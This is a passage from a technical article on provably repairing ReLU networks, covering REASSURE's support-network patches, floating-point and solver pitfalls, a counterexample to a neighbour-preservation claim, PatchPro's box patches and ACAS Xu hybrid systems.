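Wherever γV ≥ 1, the subtracted amount is at least K, so both terms are zero and the outer max in g is unnecessary. The two versions of h agree at every input in the domain. At (0.47, 0.97), for instance, V = 0.03 and KγV = 0.3, as before.

The rewritten patch has two hidden layers instead of three. The first has one unit per inequality to compute V, and one per output to carry p forward as p + K, which is never negative on the domain and so passes through a ReLU unchanged. The second has two units per output. The example therefore needs five hidden units in total, compared with nine for the longer formula if it also uses one carrying unit per layer.

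*ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) proves that two hidden layers are also the minimum for a patch of this kind when there are two or more inputs. A network with one hidden layer computes a constant plus a weighted sum of terms max(0, w · x + b). Each term has a kink, a sudden change of slope, along the whole line or plane w · x + b = 0. Kinks on different planes cannot cancel each other, because two different planes share at most a set of lower dimension. Kinks on the same plane either cancel along the whole plane or not at all, so any kink that remains extends to infinity. A function that is zero outside a bounded region has no kinks outside it, so it has none anywhere and must be zero everywhere.

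The argument fails when the network has a single input, because the "plane" is then a point. In that case, three units in one layer are enough to make a function that rises from zero to a peak and returns to zero.

Real input domains are bounded, and for them the proof assumes that the patched area does not touch the domain's edge, but many violating regions do. One hidden layer can be enough for such a region if a single flat side separates it from the rest of the domain. For example, one pair of units can lower the output by 1 wherever x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1. One hidden layer is not enough for the running example, because the patch would need a kink near the border z₁ = 0, and that kink would continue past the corner (0.2, 0.4) to the far side of the square, where the patch should be zero.

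According to the same work, ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers suffice to represent any continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs, which means ten layers for 784 pixels. Two are enough for a patch because it doesn't have to take an exact shape in the transition layer.

*Two-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks and finite elements* (2024) also builds a function that vanishes outside a polytope, but places the sloping part just inside the border. This works for an approximation, where wrong values in a thin strip do little harm, but not for a repair, because inputs just inside the border would get only part of their correction. For a function that is constant on each polygon of a mesh with 18 polygons, 24 interior lines and 5 boundary lines, the paper's network has 53 units in the first layer and 19 in the second.

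### Choosing γ

Fu and Li prove that once γ is large enough, the patched network is identical to the original on every linear region that does not touch A. They leave a lower bound on γ for future work, but one is easy to compute from the total violation V.

The patch is exactly zero wherever V(x) ≥ 1/γ. So to protect a polytope B that does not touch A, find the smallest value δ that V takes on B and choose γ ≥ 1/δ. This is a linear program:

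minimize v₁ + … + v_m

subject to vᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ wᵢ · x − tᵢ for every i, with x in B.

At the optimum, each vᵢ equals the violation of inequality i. In the example, if B is the set of inputs with x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, the smallest violation in B is 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, at the corner (0.3, 0.8), so γ = 5 is large enough to leave every output in B unchanged.

A network has finitely many linear regions, and each one that does not touch A has its own positive δ. The smallest δ gives a γ that protects all of these regions, which is why Fu and Li's guarantee holds. Finding the smallest δ would require listing the regions, which is rarely feasible. An engineer is more likely to want to protect particular inputs or boxes. For a set of test images, the engineer can compute V at each image outside A and set γ to at least the reciprocal of the smallest value, without solving a linear program.

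The width 1/γ is measured in the values of the inequalities, not in input-space distance. Across the border z₂ = 0, whose coefficients (2, −1) have length √5, a layer with γ = 10 is 0.045 wide. Inequalities from deep units can have coefficients of very different lengths, which makes the layer thicker on some sides than on others. Dividing each inequality by the length of its coefficient vector makes these thicknesses equal. The layer still extends further at sharp corners, where an input can be some distance from A but violate two inequalities only slightly. In two dimensions, with normalized inequalities, it extends 5.7/γ beyond the tip of a 10-degree corner.

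### The price of a steep edge

A large γ protects more of the input space but makes the patch steep. In the transition layer, the subtracted amount KγV grows at a rate of Kγ times the length of wᵢ. Across the border z₂ = 0, that rate is about 22 per unit of distance with γ = 10 and about 2,200 with γ = 1,000, while the original network's output never changes faster than about 3.2.

This weakens robustness certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a network's outputs can change. Murray (2026) studies such certificates in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. An input is certified if its highest output exceeds every other by a margin greater than the constant times the size of the permitted disturbance. The constant is global, so it must account for the steepest part of the patch even when the input is far from it. If Kγ = 1,000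 and the inequalities are normalized, a disturbance of 0.01 can require a margin of 10 or more at every input.

Steepness also enlarges rounding errors. Networks often run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Deep inside A, where the slack is large, Fu and Li's pair of units subtracts one large number from another to get 1. Near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so small differences in how the two units round can change g by several hundredths. Above 2²⁵, or about 34 million, adding 1 to a 32-bit number has no effect, so the pair gives 0 instead of 1 and the correction disappears.

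Murray showed experimentally that large cancelling terms of this kind can invalidate a proof. He tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certifier formally verified under the assumption of exact arithmetic. On the original network, he found no certified test image with a misclassified image within the standard distance. He then added a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this barely alters the network, and the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding error grew by about six orders of magnitude. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a neighbour that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other image classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates, and the 370 were 7.9 per cent of the certificates issued for that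 classifier. Murray chose the biases adversarially, which a patch designer would not do, but a support network with γs in the millions has cancelling terms of the same size.

The version of the patch written with V avoids the cancellation. Well inside A, every max(0, −sᵢ) is exactly zero even in floating-point arithmetic, so the correction doesn't shrink. Close to the border, rounding can still shrink it. If a slack of zero is computed as −10⁻⁷, the correction shrinks by Kγ × 10⁻⁷, which is 0.1 for Kγ = 10⁶. The linear program tends to place corrected outputs right at their limits, so this shrinkage can push them past those limits. Moving the inequalities outwards by more than the rounding error, and tightening the output limits slightly before solving, leaves room for the error. The transition layer then starts slightly further out.

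Large coefficients also cause problems for verification programs. Many of these programs translate the network into a mixed-integer program, in which each unit has a variable y, restricted to 0 or 1, that records whether the unit is active. The constraint output ≤ My, where M is an upper bound on the unit's output, forces the output to zero when y = 0. For a unit in the support network, M is about γ times the largest slack. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a guide to the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, gives an example in which M is a million. By default, the solver treats any y within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole, so 0.0000099999 counts as 0 but still permits an output of 9.999. An error that large in one unit can move g anywhere between 0 and 1, so the solver may report violations that do not exist.

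A verifier can also produce a false proof. The guide starts with a model that solves correctly and randomly rescales its columns by factors of up to 10⁸, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. The solver then returns "infeasible or unbounded". A verifier searching a bounded box for a violating input would treat that result as proof that none exists. Gurobi advises keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude, ideally between 10⁻³ and 10⁶, which limits how large a patch's Kγ can be in practice.

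Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already exploited such gaps. They searched for counterexamples to a verifier's robustness claims about a trained network, and they designed other networks to make a verifier give wrong answers. Verifying the floating-point program itself would close the gap, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools that analyse program code scale poorly to large networks, and practitioners fall back on infinite-precision models or on testing. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per input, but it relies on a global Lipschitz constant, which a steep patch increases.

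All this favours the smallest γ that protects the inputs that matter.

### Do correct neighbours stay correct?

Regions that share a border with A cannot all stay unchanged. But Fu and Li claim that, for large enough γ, a neighbouring region that met the specification before the repair still meets it afterwards. Their proof works through the possible cases for one output at a time.

For a single output with an upper and a lower limit, the claim is true. Suppose x is in the transition layer, in a neighbour that was correct, and the upper limit is b. If p(x) is negative or zero, the patch can only lower the output, which was already at most b. If p(x) is positive, the patched output is either f(x), which is fine, or

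f(x) + p(x) − KγV(x).

On the border of A, f + p is at most b because the correction works there. Between the border and a point x outside A, f + p can rise by at most CV(x), where the constant C depends on the slopes of f and p and on the shape of A. The patched output is therefore at most b + (C − Kγ)V(x), which is at most b when γ ≥ C/K. The lower limit follows in the same way, as does a bound on the size of the change. With γ this large, the patch never changes an output in the transition layer by more than H, the maximum change on A.

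The argument extends to any number of outputs provided each has its own fixed limits. It breaks down when a condition combines several outputs, as a small example shows. Let

f(x) = (12 max(0, x), 0) for x between −1 and 1,

and require y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 0. The network has two linear regions. For x ≤ 0 the output is (0, 0), which is allowed. For x > 0 it is (12x, 0), which is not, so A is the interval from 0 to 1.

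At x = 1 the correction must lower y₁ + 2y₂ by 12. Changing both outputs by −4 does this, and no smaller maximum is possible, so H = 4. One optimal correction is

p(x) = (4 − 8x, −2 − 2x).

The function p equals (4, −2) at x = 0 and (−4, −4) at x = 1. The corrected outputs satisfy y₁ + 2y₂ = 0 at both ends, and therefore on all of A. The largest entry of p over the whole domain is 12, at x = −1, so K = 12.

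Just to the left of zero, the original output is (0, 0) and the patched output is whatever remains of the correction. The table gives the values that the outputs approach as γ grows:

| Input x | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ + 2y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| −1/(12γ) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| −1/(6γ) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1/(4γ) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1/(3γ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At x = −1/(6γ), g is 5/6 and each correction shrinks by 2, which removes the whole correction to y₂ but only half the correction to y₁. The exact output there is (2 + 4/(3γ), 0), which violates the specification for every γ. A larger γ shortens the interval where the violation occurs but does not make the violation smaller.

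Both ends of the path from (4, −2) to (0, 0) are allowed, and so is every point on the straight line between them, because the allowed outputs form a convex set. Multiplying p by g would follow that line, but subtracting the same amount from each output follows a bent path that leaves the allowed set. A single output has only one path between two values, so a proof that treats outputs separately misses the problem.

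The theorem still fails if each output has its own K. Separate values do work in this example, where the bounds are 12 and 4, but if the domain runs only from −0.1 to 1, the bounds are 4.8 and 4. The correction to y₂ then reaches zero first again, and at x = −1/(2γ) the patched output is about (1.6, 0).

### What the counterexample leaves standing

The patch still repairs A, since it equals p there whatever happens outside, and the guarantee for distant regions also holds. Fu and Li's soundness theorem is that the repaired network meets the entire specification, but its proof fails because it uses the claim about neighbours. In the counterexample, the specification covers the interval from −1 to 1. The original network violates it on half of that interval, and the repaired network on a fraction of about 1/(6γ). That is a great improvement for most purposes, but under the theorem there should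 be no violations. The latest revision of the preprint, from July 2022, still contains this proof.

The problem comes partly from the choice of correction. The same example has another optimal correction, p(x) = (−4x, −4x), whose largest change is also 4. This correction is zero at the border, and for γ ≥ 1 the patch built from it leaves the neighbour unchanged. Choosing the optimal correction with the smallest total change over the vertices would select it. This tie-break does not work in general, because in regions with more corners the correction often cannot be zero on every border, as in the running example.

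A more dependable remedy is to add constraints to the linear program. If the specification contains the condition a · y ≤ b, the program can require aⱼpⱼ ≤ 0 for every output j on each border with a correct neighbour, so that no output's correction increases a · y. Shrinking the corrections then cannot make a helpful change harmful, and the neighbour stays correct for large enough γ. The first correction in the counterexample violates this requirement because it raises y₁ by 4 at x = 0. The added constraints can increase H, and they can leave the program without a solution when the specification bounds a weighted sum from both sides.

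For classification, the patch's changes in the transition layer never make an input violate a specification it already met. Suppose every input in the specification must belong to class k, and let D be the largest amount by which another output exceeds output k anywhere on A. Every repair has to close a gap of D at some input, so it must change some output by at least D/2. Raising output k by D/2 and lowering all the others by D/2 throughout A repairs the network with this minimum change. With K = D/2, the patch in the transition layer raises output k by some amount between 0 and D/2 and lowers the others by the same amount, so for any γ it never reduces output k's margin over the others. Fu and Li's HCAS requirement, that "strong right" have the highest output, is a specification of this kind.

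The constant correction has two drawbacks. It changes every output on A by the maximum amount, even at inputs the network already classified correctly, where a sloping correction might make a much smaller change. And it protects only neighbours that should also belong to class k. If the class should change at the border of A, the patch may wrongly push inputs in the transition layer into class k. The neighbour theorem does not cover these inputs because they lie outside the specification.

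### Verifying the transition layer

When no such argument applies, a direct check can settle whether a particular patch is safe. The patch is exactly p on A and exactly zero beyond the transition layer, so a single patch can only introduce new violations inside that layer. (Where two patched regions touch, their patches also affect each other.)

The layer is not convex, since it wraps around A, but m thin polytopes cover it. The one for inequality i contains the inputs that satisfy

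tᵢ ≤ wᵢ · x ≤ tᵢ + 1/γ,

and wⱼ · x ≤ tⱼ + 1/γ for every other inequality j.

Each thin polytope is cut down to the inputs that the specification covers. The patched network f + h is itself a ReLU network, so the region-by-region search that found the original violations also works here. If the search finds no violation in any of these polytopes, the patch has introduced none anywhere.

The counterexample has one thin polytope, the interval from −1/γ to 0. The patched network has three linear pieces on this interval, and y₁ + 2y₂ reaches its maximum of about 2 at the input where the correction to y₂ falls to zero. The check fails and returns that input, which the engineer can use to choose a different correction.

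The check involves three or four thin polytopes for a typical HCAS region, but it can involve hundreds for an image classifier, each in 784 dimensions. The patch is also steepest in these polytopes, so a solver's tolerances have the most effect there. A reported violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input, but a report that none exists depends on the solver's arithmetic.

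## Trained patches switched on by an explicit input test

REASSURE reduces its correction gradually across a transition layer, whereas PatchPro's indicator switches its correction off abruptly. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) first presented the method as *ADVREPAIR* and renamed it PatchPro in a later version.

The repair starts from a set of correctly classified inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For each one, an attack program supplies an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies. The box Bᵢ contains every input that differs from xᵢ by at most r in each coordinate, and it gets its own patch Pᵢ, a small network with as many outputs as the original network f. A new input x then goes through these steps:

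1. The indicator compares x with the stored centres to find out whether x lies in a listed box.
2. If x lies in Bᵢ, the repaired network outputs f(x) + Pᵢ(x).
3. If x lies in no box, a separate rule may assign it patches that were trained for other inputs.

A box can cross many linear regions, which rules out the vertex check. It may also leave out some inputs on which the network is wrong. In the running example, the box of radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0.9) covers inputs with both coordinates between 0.8 and 1. At (0.75, 0.95), outside the box, the output is 2.2, still above the limit of 2. REASSURE would have corrected that input because it lies in the same linear region as (0.9, 0.9).

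### Training against a bound

Chi and colleagues use DeepPoly, a verification program from 2019, to cover a whole box without listing its linear regions. DeepPoly bounds each unit's output above and below by affine functions. If the unit's weighted sum z keeps the same sign throughout the box, both functions equal the output. If z runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper function is the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the unit's graph, and the lower function is either 0 or z. DeepPoly then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit by its upper or lower function according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The result is an upper bound on the quantity of interest that is affine in the input.

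Here that quantity is the amount by which a wrong class exceeds the right one. Let k be the right class for Bᵢ and let f̂ = f + Pᵢ. For each wrong class j, DeepPoly finds a vector α and a number β such that, everywhere in the box,

f̂ⱼ(x) − f̂ₖ(x) ≤ α · x + β.

The right-hand side is largest at a corner of the box, where it equals

Uⱼ = α · xᵢ + β + r(|α₁| + |α₂| + …).

The training loss is the sum of max(0, Uⱼ) over the wrong classes. When it reaches zero, no wrong class can score higher than class k anywhere in the box, which proves the property. Ties are still possible at zero loss, but a small safety margin would rule them out. The bounds depend on the patch's weights through ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can reduce the loss.

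A positive loss does not prove that an error exists, because the bound may be loose. Take the running example with the whole unit square as the box and y ≤ 2 as the only requirement. Both weighted sums run from −1 to 2, so DeepPoly replaces each unit by the line 2(z + 1)/3. This gives

y ≤ 2x₁ + 2x₂/3 + 2/3,

which reaches 3.33 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 3. An affine patch would have to lower the output there by 1.33 before the loss reached zero, when lowering it by 1 is enough.

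If training stalls, PatchPro bisects the boxes with the largest losses. For each of these boxes, it multiplies the width in each coordinate by the derivative of the loss in that coordinate, then cuts along the coordinate with the largest product. The halves keep the same patch, and training continues on the sum of their losses. In the example, the widths are equal and the derivatives are 2 and 2/3, so PatchPro cuts the box at x₁ = 0.5.

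| Inputs | True maximum of y | DeepPoly's bound | Bound with a patch of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

After one cut, DeepPoly can prove that a patch of −1 works.

Bisection helps most when there are few inputs. Halving every side of a box produces 32 pieces with five inputs but 2⁷⁸⁴ with 784 pixels, so for images PatchPro relies almost entirely on training. It stops after a set number of rounds and returns the network without a proof if any loss is still positive. This happened on a small handwritten-digit network with r = 0.3, where Chi and colleagues repaired 996 of 1,000 known adversarial examples. A proof for a box would have covered its adversarial example, so at least four boxes had no proof. REASSURE's linear program, by contrast, always has a solution.

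### What the proof rests on

DeepPoly's proof covers f + Pᵢ on Bᵢ, so the indicator has to send every input in Bᵢ to Pᵢ. Comparing x with a stored centre does this reliably, whereas a trained error predictor like Kauschke and colleagues' can miss some inputs. Rounding error can still make the comparison wrong at the edge of a box, where many attacks end up because they push pixels as far as the radius allows. Training the patch on a slightly wider box than the one promised, and having the indicator test for the wider box, removes this risk.

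The repair can fail where two boxes overlap, which happens exactly when their centres differ by at most 2r in every coordinate. If the boxes have different labels, no classifier can satisfy both properties on the overlap. Even when the labels agree, the repaired network can misclassify an input there, because it adds every patch whose box contains the input, while DeepPoly has checked each patch only by itself. Suppose the right class leads by 5 at some input and each of two patches reduces that lead by 4. Either patch alone leaves the right class ahead by 1, but together they leave it behind by 3.

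The loss does not penalize such a reduction as long as the lead stays positive. When the labels agree, using only one patch on an overlap restores the proof. Overlaps are easy to detect in advance, since 1,000 boxes require only 499,500 comparisons between centres.

If the assignment rule assigns no patch to inputs outside the boxes, their outputs are exactly those of the original network. PatchPro has no transition layer, so it needs no slope parameter and avoids the numerical problems of a steep edge.

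The input test makes the patched network discontinuous, because the output jumps by the full value of the patch at the edge of a box. If the box around (0.9, 0.9) has a constant patch of −1, the output at (0.8, 0.9) falls from 2.3 to 1.3, but immediately to the left of the box it is still about 2.3. For a classifier, robustness therefore fades towards the edge. An input whose largest coordinate difference from the centre is s has a guaranteed radius of only r − s.

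The repaired system is no longer a single ReLU network, so a verification program that accepts only networks must check each box separately with its own patch, then check the original network on the remaining inputs.

### A constant would prove the same property

A much simpler patch works for a box with only one correct label. It adds a constant M to only the output for the correct class k. The property holds if M is greater than the largest amount by which any wrong class's output exceeds class k's in the box. One run of DeepPoly on the original network gives an upper bound on that amount, so any M above the bound works. This method requires no training or bisection and always succeeds. In effect, the system checks whether an input is in the box and, if it is, returns the box's stored label.

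Training therefore adds nothing to the proof of a single-label property. It doesn't guarantee a small change either, since the loss has no term for the size of the patch. A constant just above DeepPoly's limit changes only one output.

A patch that varies with the input is useful when the outputs have both a lower and an upper limit. In the running example, the outputs range from 0 to 3 but must stay between 0 and 2. Adding a constant shifts this range without narrowing it, so it cannot fit within the limits. A sloping patch can compress the range, as REASSURE's corrections do.

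A crude patch that satisfies a property can also have side effects. Chi and colleagues repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated the benchmark's second property, which requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the highest when a much slower intruder is far away. Subtracting a large constant from that score satisfies the property. But ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the network would then advise "clear of conflict" at every input in the box, including those where it used to advise a turn. A patch that makes smaller changes could avoid this, but PatchPro's loss does not favor smaller changes.

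The other possible benefit of training is generalization. A patch trained on one image might learn a correction that also protects similar images, which a stored label cannot do. Chi and colleagues claim this benefit, which depends on how PatchPro chooses patches for inputs outside the listed boxes.

### Assigning patches to all other inputs

For an input x′ outside every box, PatchPro runs the original network and takes its predicted class, k. It considers only patches trained for boxes labelled k and ranks them by the cosine similarity between the outputs f(x′) and f(xᵢ), which is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional. It then adds the ten highest-ranked patches to the output.

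For large networks, PatchPro places the patches at an inner layer and ranks them by the cosine similarity between the two inputs at that layer multiplied by the distance between them. It selects the patches with the highest products, so among equally similar examples it selects the most distant. This conflicts with the paper's text, which describes a small distance as a sign that the patch will work.

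Chi and colleagues also describe two variants that use the original network's output as the indicator, so they need no list of boxes to choose a patch and the rule extends to new inputs. One variant has a patch for each predicted class, and the other has a patch for each combination of highest- and second-highest-scoring class.

With patches assigned this way, the patched network no longer matches the original exactly outside the boxes. Its behaviour there is also unproven, because DeepPoly checked each patch on a different box, not the sum of ten patches. If every patch favours class k, their sum probably does too, but this is not guaranteed.

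PatchPro chooses the patches for a clean input x′ before any attack, then uses the same patches for every input within distance r of x′. If PatchPro ran the selection rule again on a successfully attacked image, the original network would predict the wrong class and the rule would select patches trained to favour that class, so the repair would tend to reinforce the error.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a misclassified input may receive unsuitable patches, which may cause the repair to fail. For adversarial inputs, they suggest adding a detector that samples nearby inputs to recognize the attack and recover the correct class.

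### What the defence results mean

To test the repaired networks, Chi and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that searches the neighbourhood of an image for a misclassified input. They count an image as defended if the search fails. (Their printed formula counts the successful attacks instead, but their discussion treats a high score as good.)

PatchPro repaired two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. AutoAttack found no misclassified input in any repaired box, a defence rate of 100 per cent. This rate comes from testing alone, because the patches for these networks act at an inner layer, where PatchPro does not provide a proof. A deployed system could reproduce it, because the indicator finds the patch using only the box that contains the image, and an attack that keeps the image inside a listed box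 does not change that.

When the 10,000 test images were attacked, the repaired VGG19 classified 93.4 per cent of them correctly and the repaired ResNet18 88.3 per cent, which equals the two networks' accuracy on clean images. These figures were the same whether the radius was 4/255 or 8/255 and whether Chi and colleagues repaired 50 examples or 1,000. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, two larger networks reached 64.4 and 68.2 per cent, again regardless of the radius and the number of repaired examples.

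Such constancy is unusual, since a larger radius gives the attacker more freedom and would normally lower the score. The constant patch causes it. Suppose the assignment rule takes the original network's prediction k on the clean image and adds a very large M to output k. The repaired network then predicts k for every altered version of that image, so defended accuracy equals clean accuracy at any radius, and accuracy on clean images doesn't change. This requires no repaired examples and no knowledge of attacks.

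The CIFAR-10 results are therefore what one would expect if the trained patches only held the original prediction in place, so they do not show that the patches learned a correction that generalizes. On the small digit network with r = 0.3, the trained patches did worse than constants would have. Defended accuracy varied between about 86 and 96 per cent depending on the number of repaired examples. At smaller radii the same network reached 96.6 per cent, which constants would have maintained at any radius.

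A deployed system receives a single image and doesn't know whether someone has altered it. To reproduce the reported accuracy, it would need either the clean image or the original network's prediction for the clean image. With either one, it wouldn't need a patch, because that prediction is the answer the test counts as a successful defence. A detector that recovers the right class from the attacked image could be used instead, but the system's accuracy would then depend on the detector, including how well it resists attackers who know about it. A test of the defence would give the assignment rule only the attacked image and let the attacker take the rule into account.

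### Sending unproved inputs to another component

An indicator can also send an input to a different component instead of adding a patch. This works well when a trusted but computationally intensive component already exists and a network can replace it on most inputs.

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built such a hybrid for aircraft collision avoidance. Neural networks replace the lookup tables wherever verification shows that the two agree, and an extract from the tables handles the rest. In slides on a similar hybrid, Pagetti (2023) reports that replacing the tables with networks reduces the size from 4 GB to 3 MB.

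The design takes most of its work offline:

1. The grid values of the tables divide the input space into boxes.
2. For each box, a verifier determines which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it.
3. If the tables also give all those advisories for that box, the network may handle it. Otherwise the box goes on a list of failures.
4. In flight, a check module looks up the current input. If it lies in a failed box, the system takes the advisory from the stored extract.

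All five inputs together would produce about 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but the proof covers only those speeds.

DeepPoly checked the boxes first, taking about 15 minutes for each set of networks. It can confirm agreement but not disagreement, because its bounds can be loose. Two slower, exact programs, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly had not resolved.

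The number of failures depended heavily on the networks. For the networks from the *Reluplex* paper, the list of failed boxes took 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13 per cent of the total. For two sets of networks that Damour and colleagues trained themselves, the lists took about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. They trained on the entire table and encouraged overfitting, since the table is the specification and the network has nothing beyond it to learn. (The 24 bytes store only the corners of a box, so the advisories in the extract need some additional memory.)

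This hybrid avoids the difficulty with PatchPro's assignment rule because its check module needs only the current input. This works because the tables give the correct answer for every input. An image classifier has no such table, and outside a few listed boxes nobody knows the right label in advance. Verifying entire boxes also gives a stronger guarantee than checking only grid points, as Christensen and colleagues do.

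Separating the network from the fallback also makes the system easier to justify to regulators. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) applies structured safety arguments to ACAS Xu, linking each claim about the system to the evidence for it. The work is preparation for a machine learning standard that two aviation bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are drafting.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same principle to networks that choose a sequence of actions, such as robot controllers. A common safeguard for these networks is a shield, an external program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is dangerous. A shield can guarantee safety, but running it at every step takes a lot of computation. Verification happens before deployment, so it adds no computation at run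 time, but it cannot supply a safe action when it finds a fault.

Corsi and colleagues use formal and probabilistic verification to divide the input domain into safe and unsafe regions, so that the shield is needed only in the unsafe ones. Wrongly marking a region as unsafe wastes some computation, but wrongly marking one as safe lets the network act there without a shield, so marking a region as safe requires stronger evidence.

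## Placing the patch at an inner layer of a large network

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. For a ten-class network with inputs of that size, the linear program that avoids vertices has about ten million unknowns before it includes any hidden units. Hidden units in late layers depend on most of the image, so the inequality from one of them can have 150,528 coefficients, and the patch has to store them all. Trained patches have a similar problem. Chi and colleagues report that DeepPoly needs too much memory on large networks and that its bounds become much looser over many layers.

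Both REASSURE and PatchPro therefore offer a version in which the patch reads an inner layer instead of the pixels.

### Splitting the network

Choose a hidden layer. Let f₁ be the part of the network up to and including that layer, and f₂ the part after it, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The outputs of the chosen layer are called features, and they are the coordinates of the feature space. The patched network is

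f̂(x) = f₂(f₁(x)) + h(f₁(x)).

Since f₂ is a ReLU network, REASSURE can patch it like any other. It runs the failing input x̃ through f₁, finds the linear region of f₂ that contains the resulting features, and builds the correction and the support network there. If the chosen layer has 512 units and is followed by two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs, the linear program has about 50,000 unknowns, roughly as many as it would for a small classifier of handwritten digits.

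The patch can be local only if at least one hidden layer comes after the chosen layer. In the running example, the hidden layer's features are a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂), and f₂ = a₁ + a₂. Since f₂ is affine everywhere, the whole feature space is one linear region, and REASSURE would apply its correction to every input.

### What survives the move

The patch still fixes each known bad input, because it corrects f₂ at the features that input produces. It also fixes any other failing input whose features lie in the same region, provided the same specification applies to it. Fu and Li expect this to help with undetected errors that have similar features. The patch is still local in feature space, since it is zero outside the region and its transition layer.

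A patch at an inner layer is no longer local among inputs. Suppose the layers before the patch, f₁, turn a single input x into the feature |x|, which takes only two ReLU units. A patch that corrects the output at x = 1 then makes the same change at x = −1. Large networks give the same features to far more inputs. If f₁ reduces an image with 150,528 values to 512 features, then within one linear region of f₁ the image can change in at least 150,016 independent directions without altering any feature. Classifiers depend on this, because different photographs of a dog should have similar features. But it also means a patch can change the output for photographs that look nothing like the one it was meant to correct.

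Fu and Li state that the method remains sound and complete at an inner layer, but completeness holds only if the specification can be expressed in terms of that layer's features. If two inputs have identical features there but need different labels, no patch at that layer can satisfy both.

The correction may also be larger than necessary for the whole network, even though it is minimal for f₂. A linear region of f₂ can contain combinations of features that no image produces, and the linear program makes the correction meet the specification there too.

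### The AlexNet experiment

Fu and Li tested inner-layer patching on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They kept ten of its thousand classes and replaced its last two layers with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 256 units, giving a network of about 60 million parameters. They took the inputs to repair from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The patch started at the third hidden layer from the end, and they report that it needed about a thousandth as many parameters as a patch on the pixels.

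The table shows accuracy on ordinary validation images after each repair. The original network scored 83.1 per cent.

| Points repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 68.5% | 82.9% |
| 50 | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 82.1% |

REASSURE and PRDNN fixed every point. They had almost the same accuracy after fixing ten points, but with 50 points, PRDNN lost 14.2 percentage points of accuracy and REASSURE lost only 1.8. Retraining kept more accuracy than REASSURE with 20 and 50 points. However, it used the original training data, and after 100 passes through the data it had fixed only 48 of the 50 points.

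The 1.8-point drop in accuracy results from the loss of locality, since some validation images must have had features in a patched region or its transition layer. For 20 points, the largest change to any class probability averaged only 0.0012 over the validation images. At least 1.8 per cent of the images went from right to wrong, so their probabilities changed by at most about 0.07 on average. The patch therefore mostly changed the classification of images on which the network was already close to undecided.

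Fu and Li don't report accuracy on ImageNet-A photographs outside the repair set, so their experiment doesn't show whether sharing features helped with similar errors. That would be the main benefit of giving up locality among inputs.

### Why PatchPro loses its proof

PatchPro keeps its indicator in pixel space and moves only the patch to an inner layer. An input still receives its own patch only if it lies in a listed box. Apart from the assignment rule for other inputs, the repair therefore remains local in input space, but it no longer comes with the proof.

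To prove the property for a pixel box Bᵢ, DeepPoly would need a set of features that contains f₁(x) for every x in Bᵢ. Chi and colleagues use a sampled substitute:

1. Attack the original network inside Bᵢ. One attack takes a single step in the direction that most increases the error. Another takes 50 small steps and is repeated ten times.
2. Run the adversarial examples through f₁ and record their features.
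3. Take the smallest and largest value of each feature. These limits define a box Xᵢ in feature space.
4. Train the patch against DeepPoly's bound for f₂ + Pᵢ on Xᵢ.

The box Xᵢ contains the features of the sampled attacks, but inputs that were not sampled may have features outside it. In the running example, let the pixel box be the whole unit square and suppose the attacks find (0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 1), (1, 0.8) and (1, 1). Their features give the box with a₁ between 1.6 and 2 and a₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The patch 2.4 − 2a₁ brings the output to between 1.2 and 2 everywhere in this feature box, so it passes the check. But the input (1, 0.2) has features (0.4, 1.8), and there the patch makes an existing error worse by raising the output from 2.2 to 3.8.

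The sampled attacks target the original network, but a later attacker would target the patched one and might find errors elsewhere in the feature box. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the box is not a sound enclosure and that the repair has no guarantee, so the AutoAttack tests are the only evidence that the repair works.

### PatchPro on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

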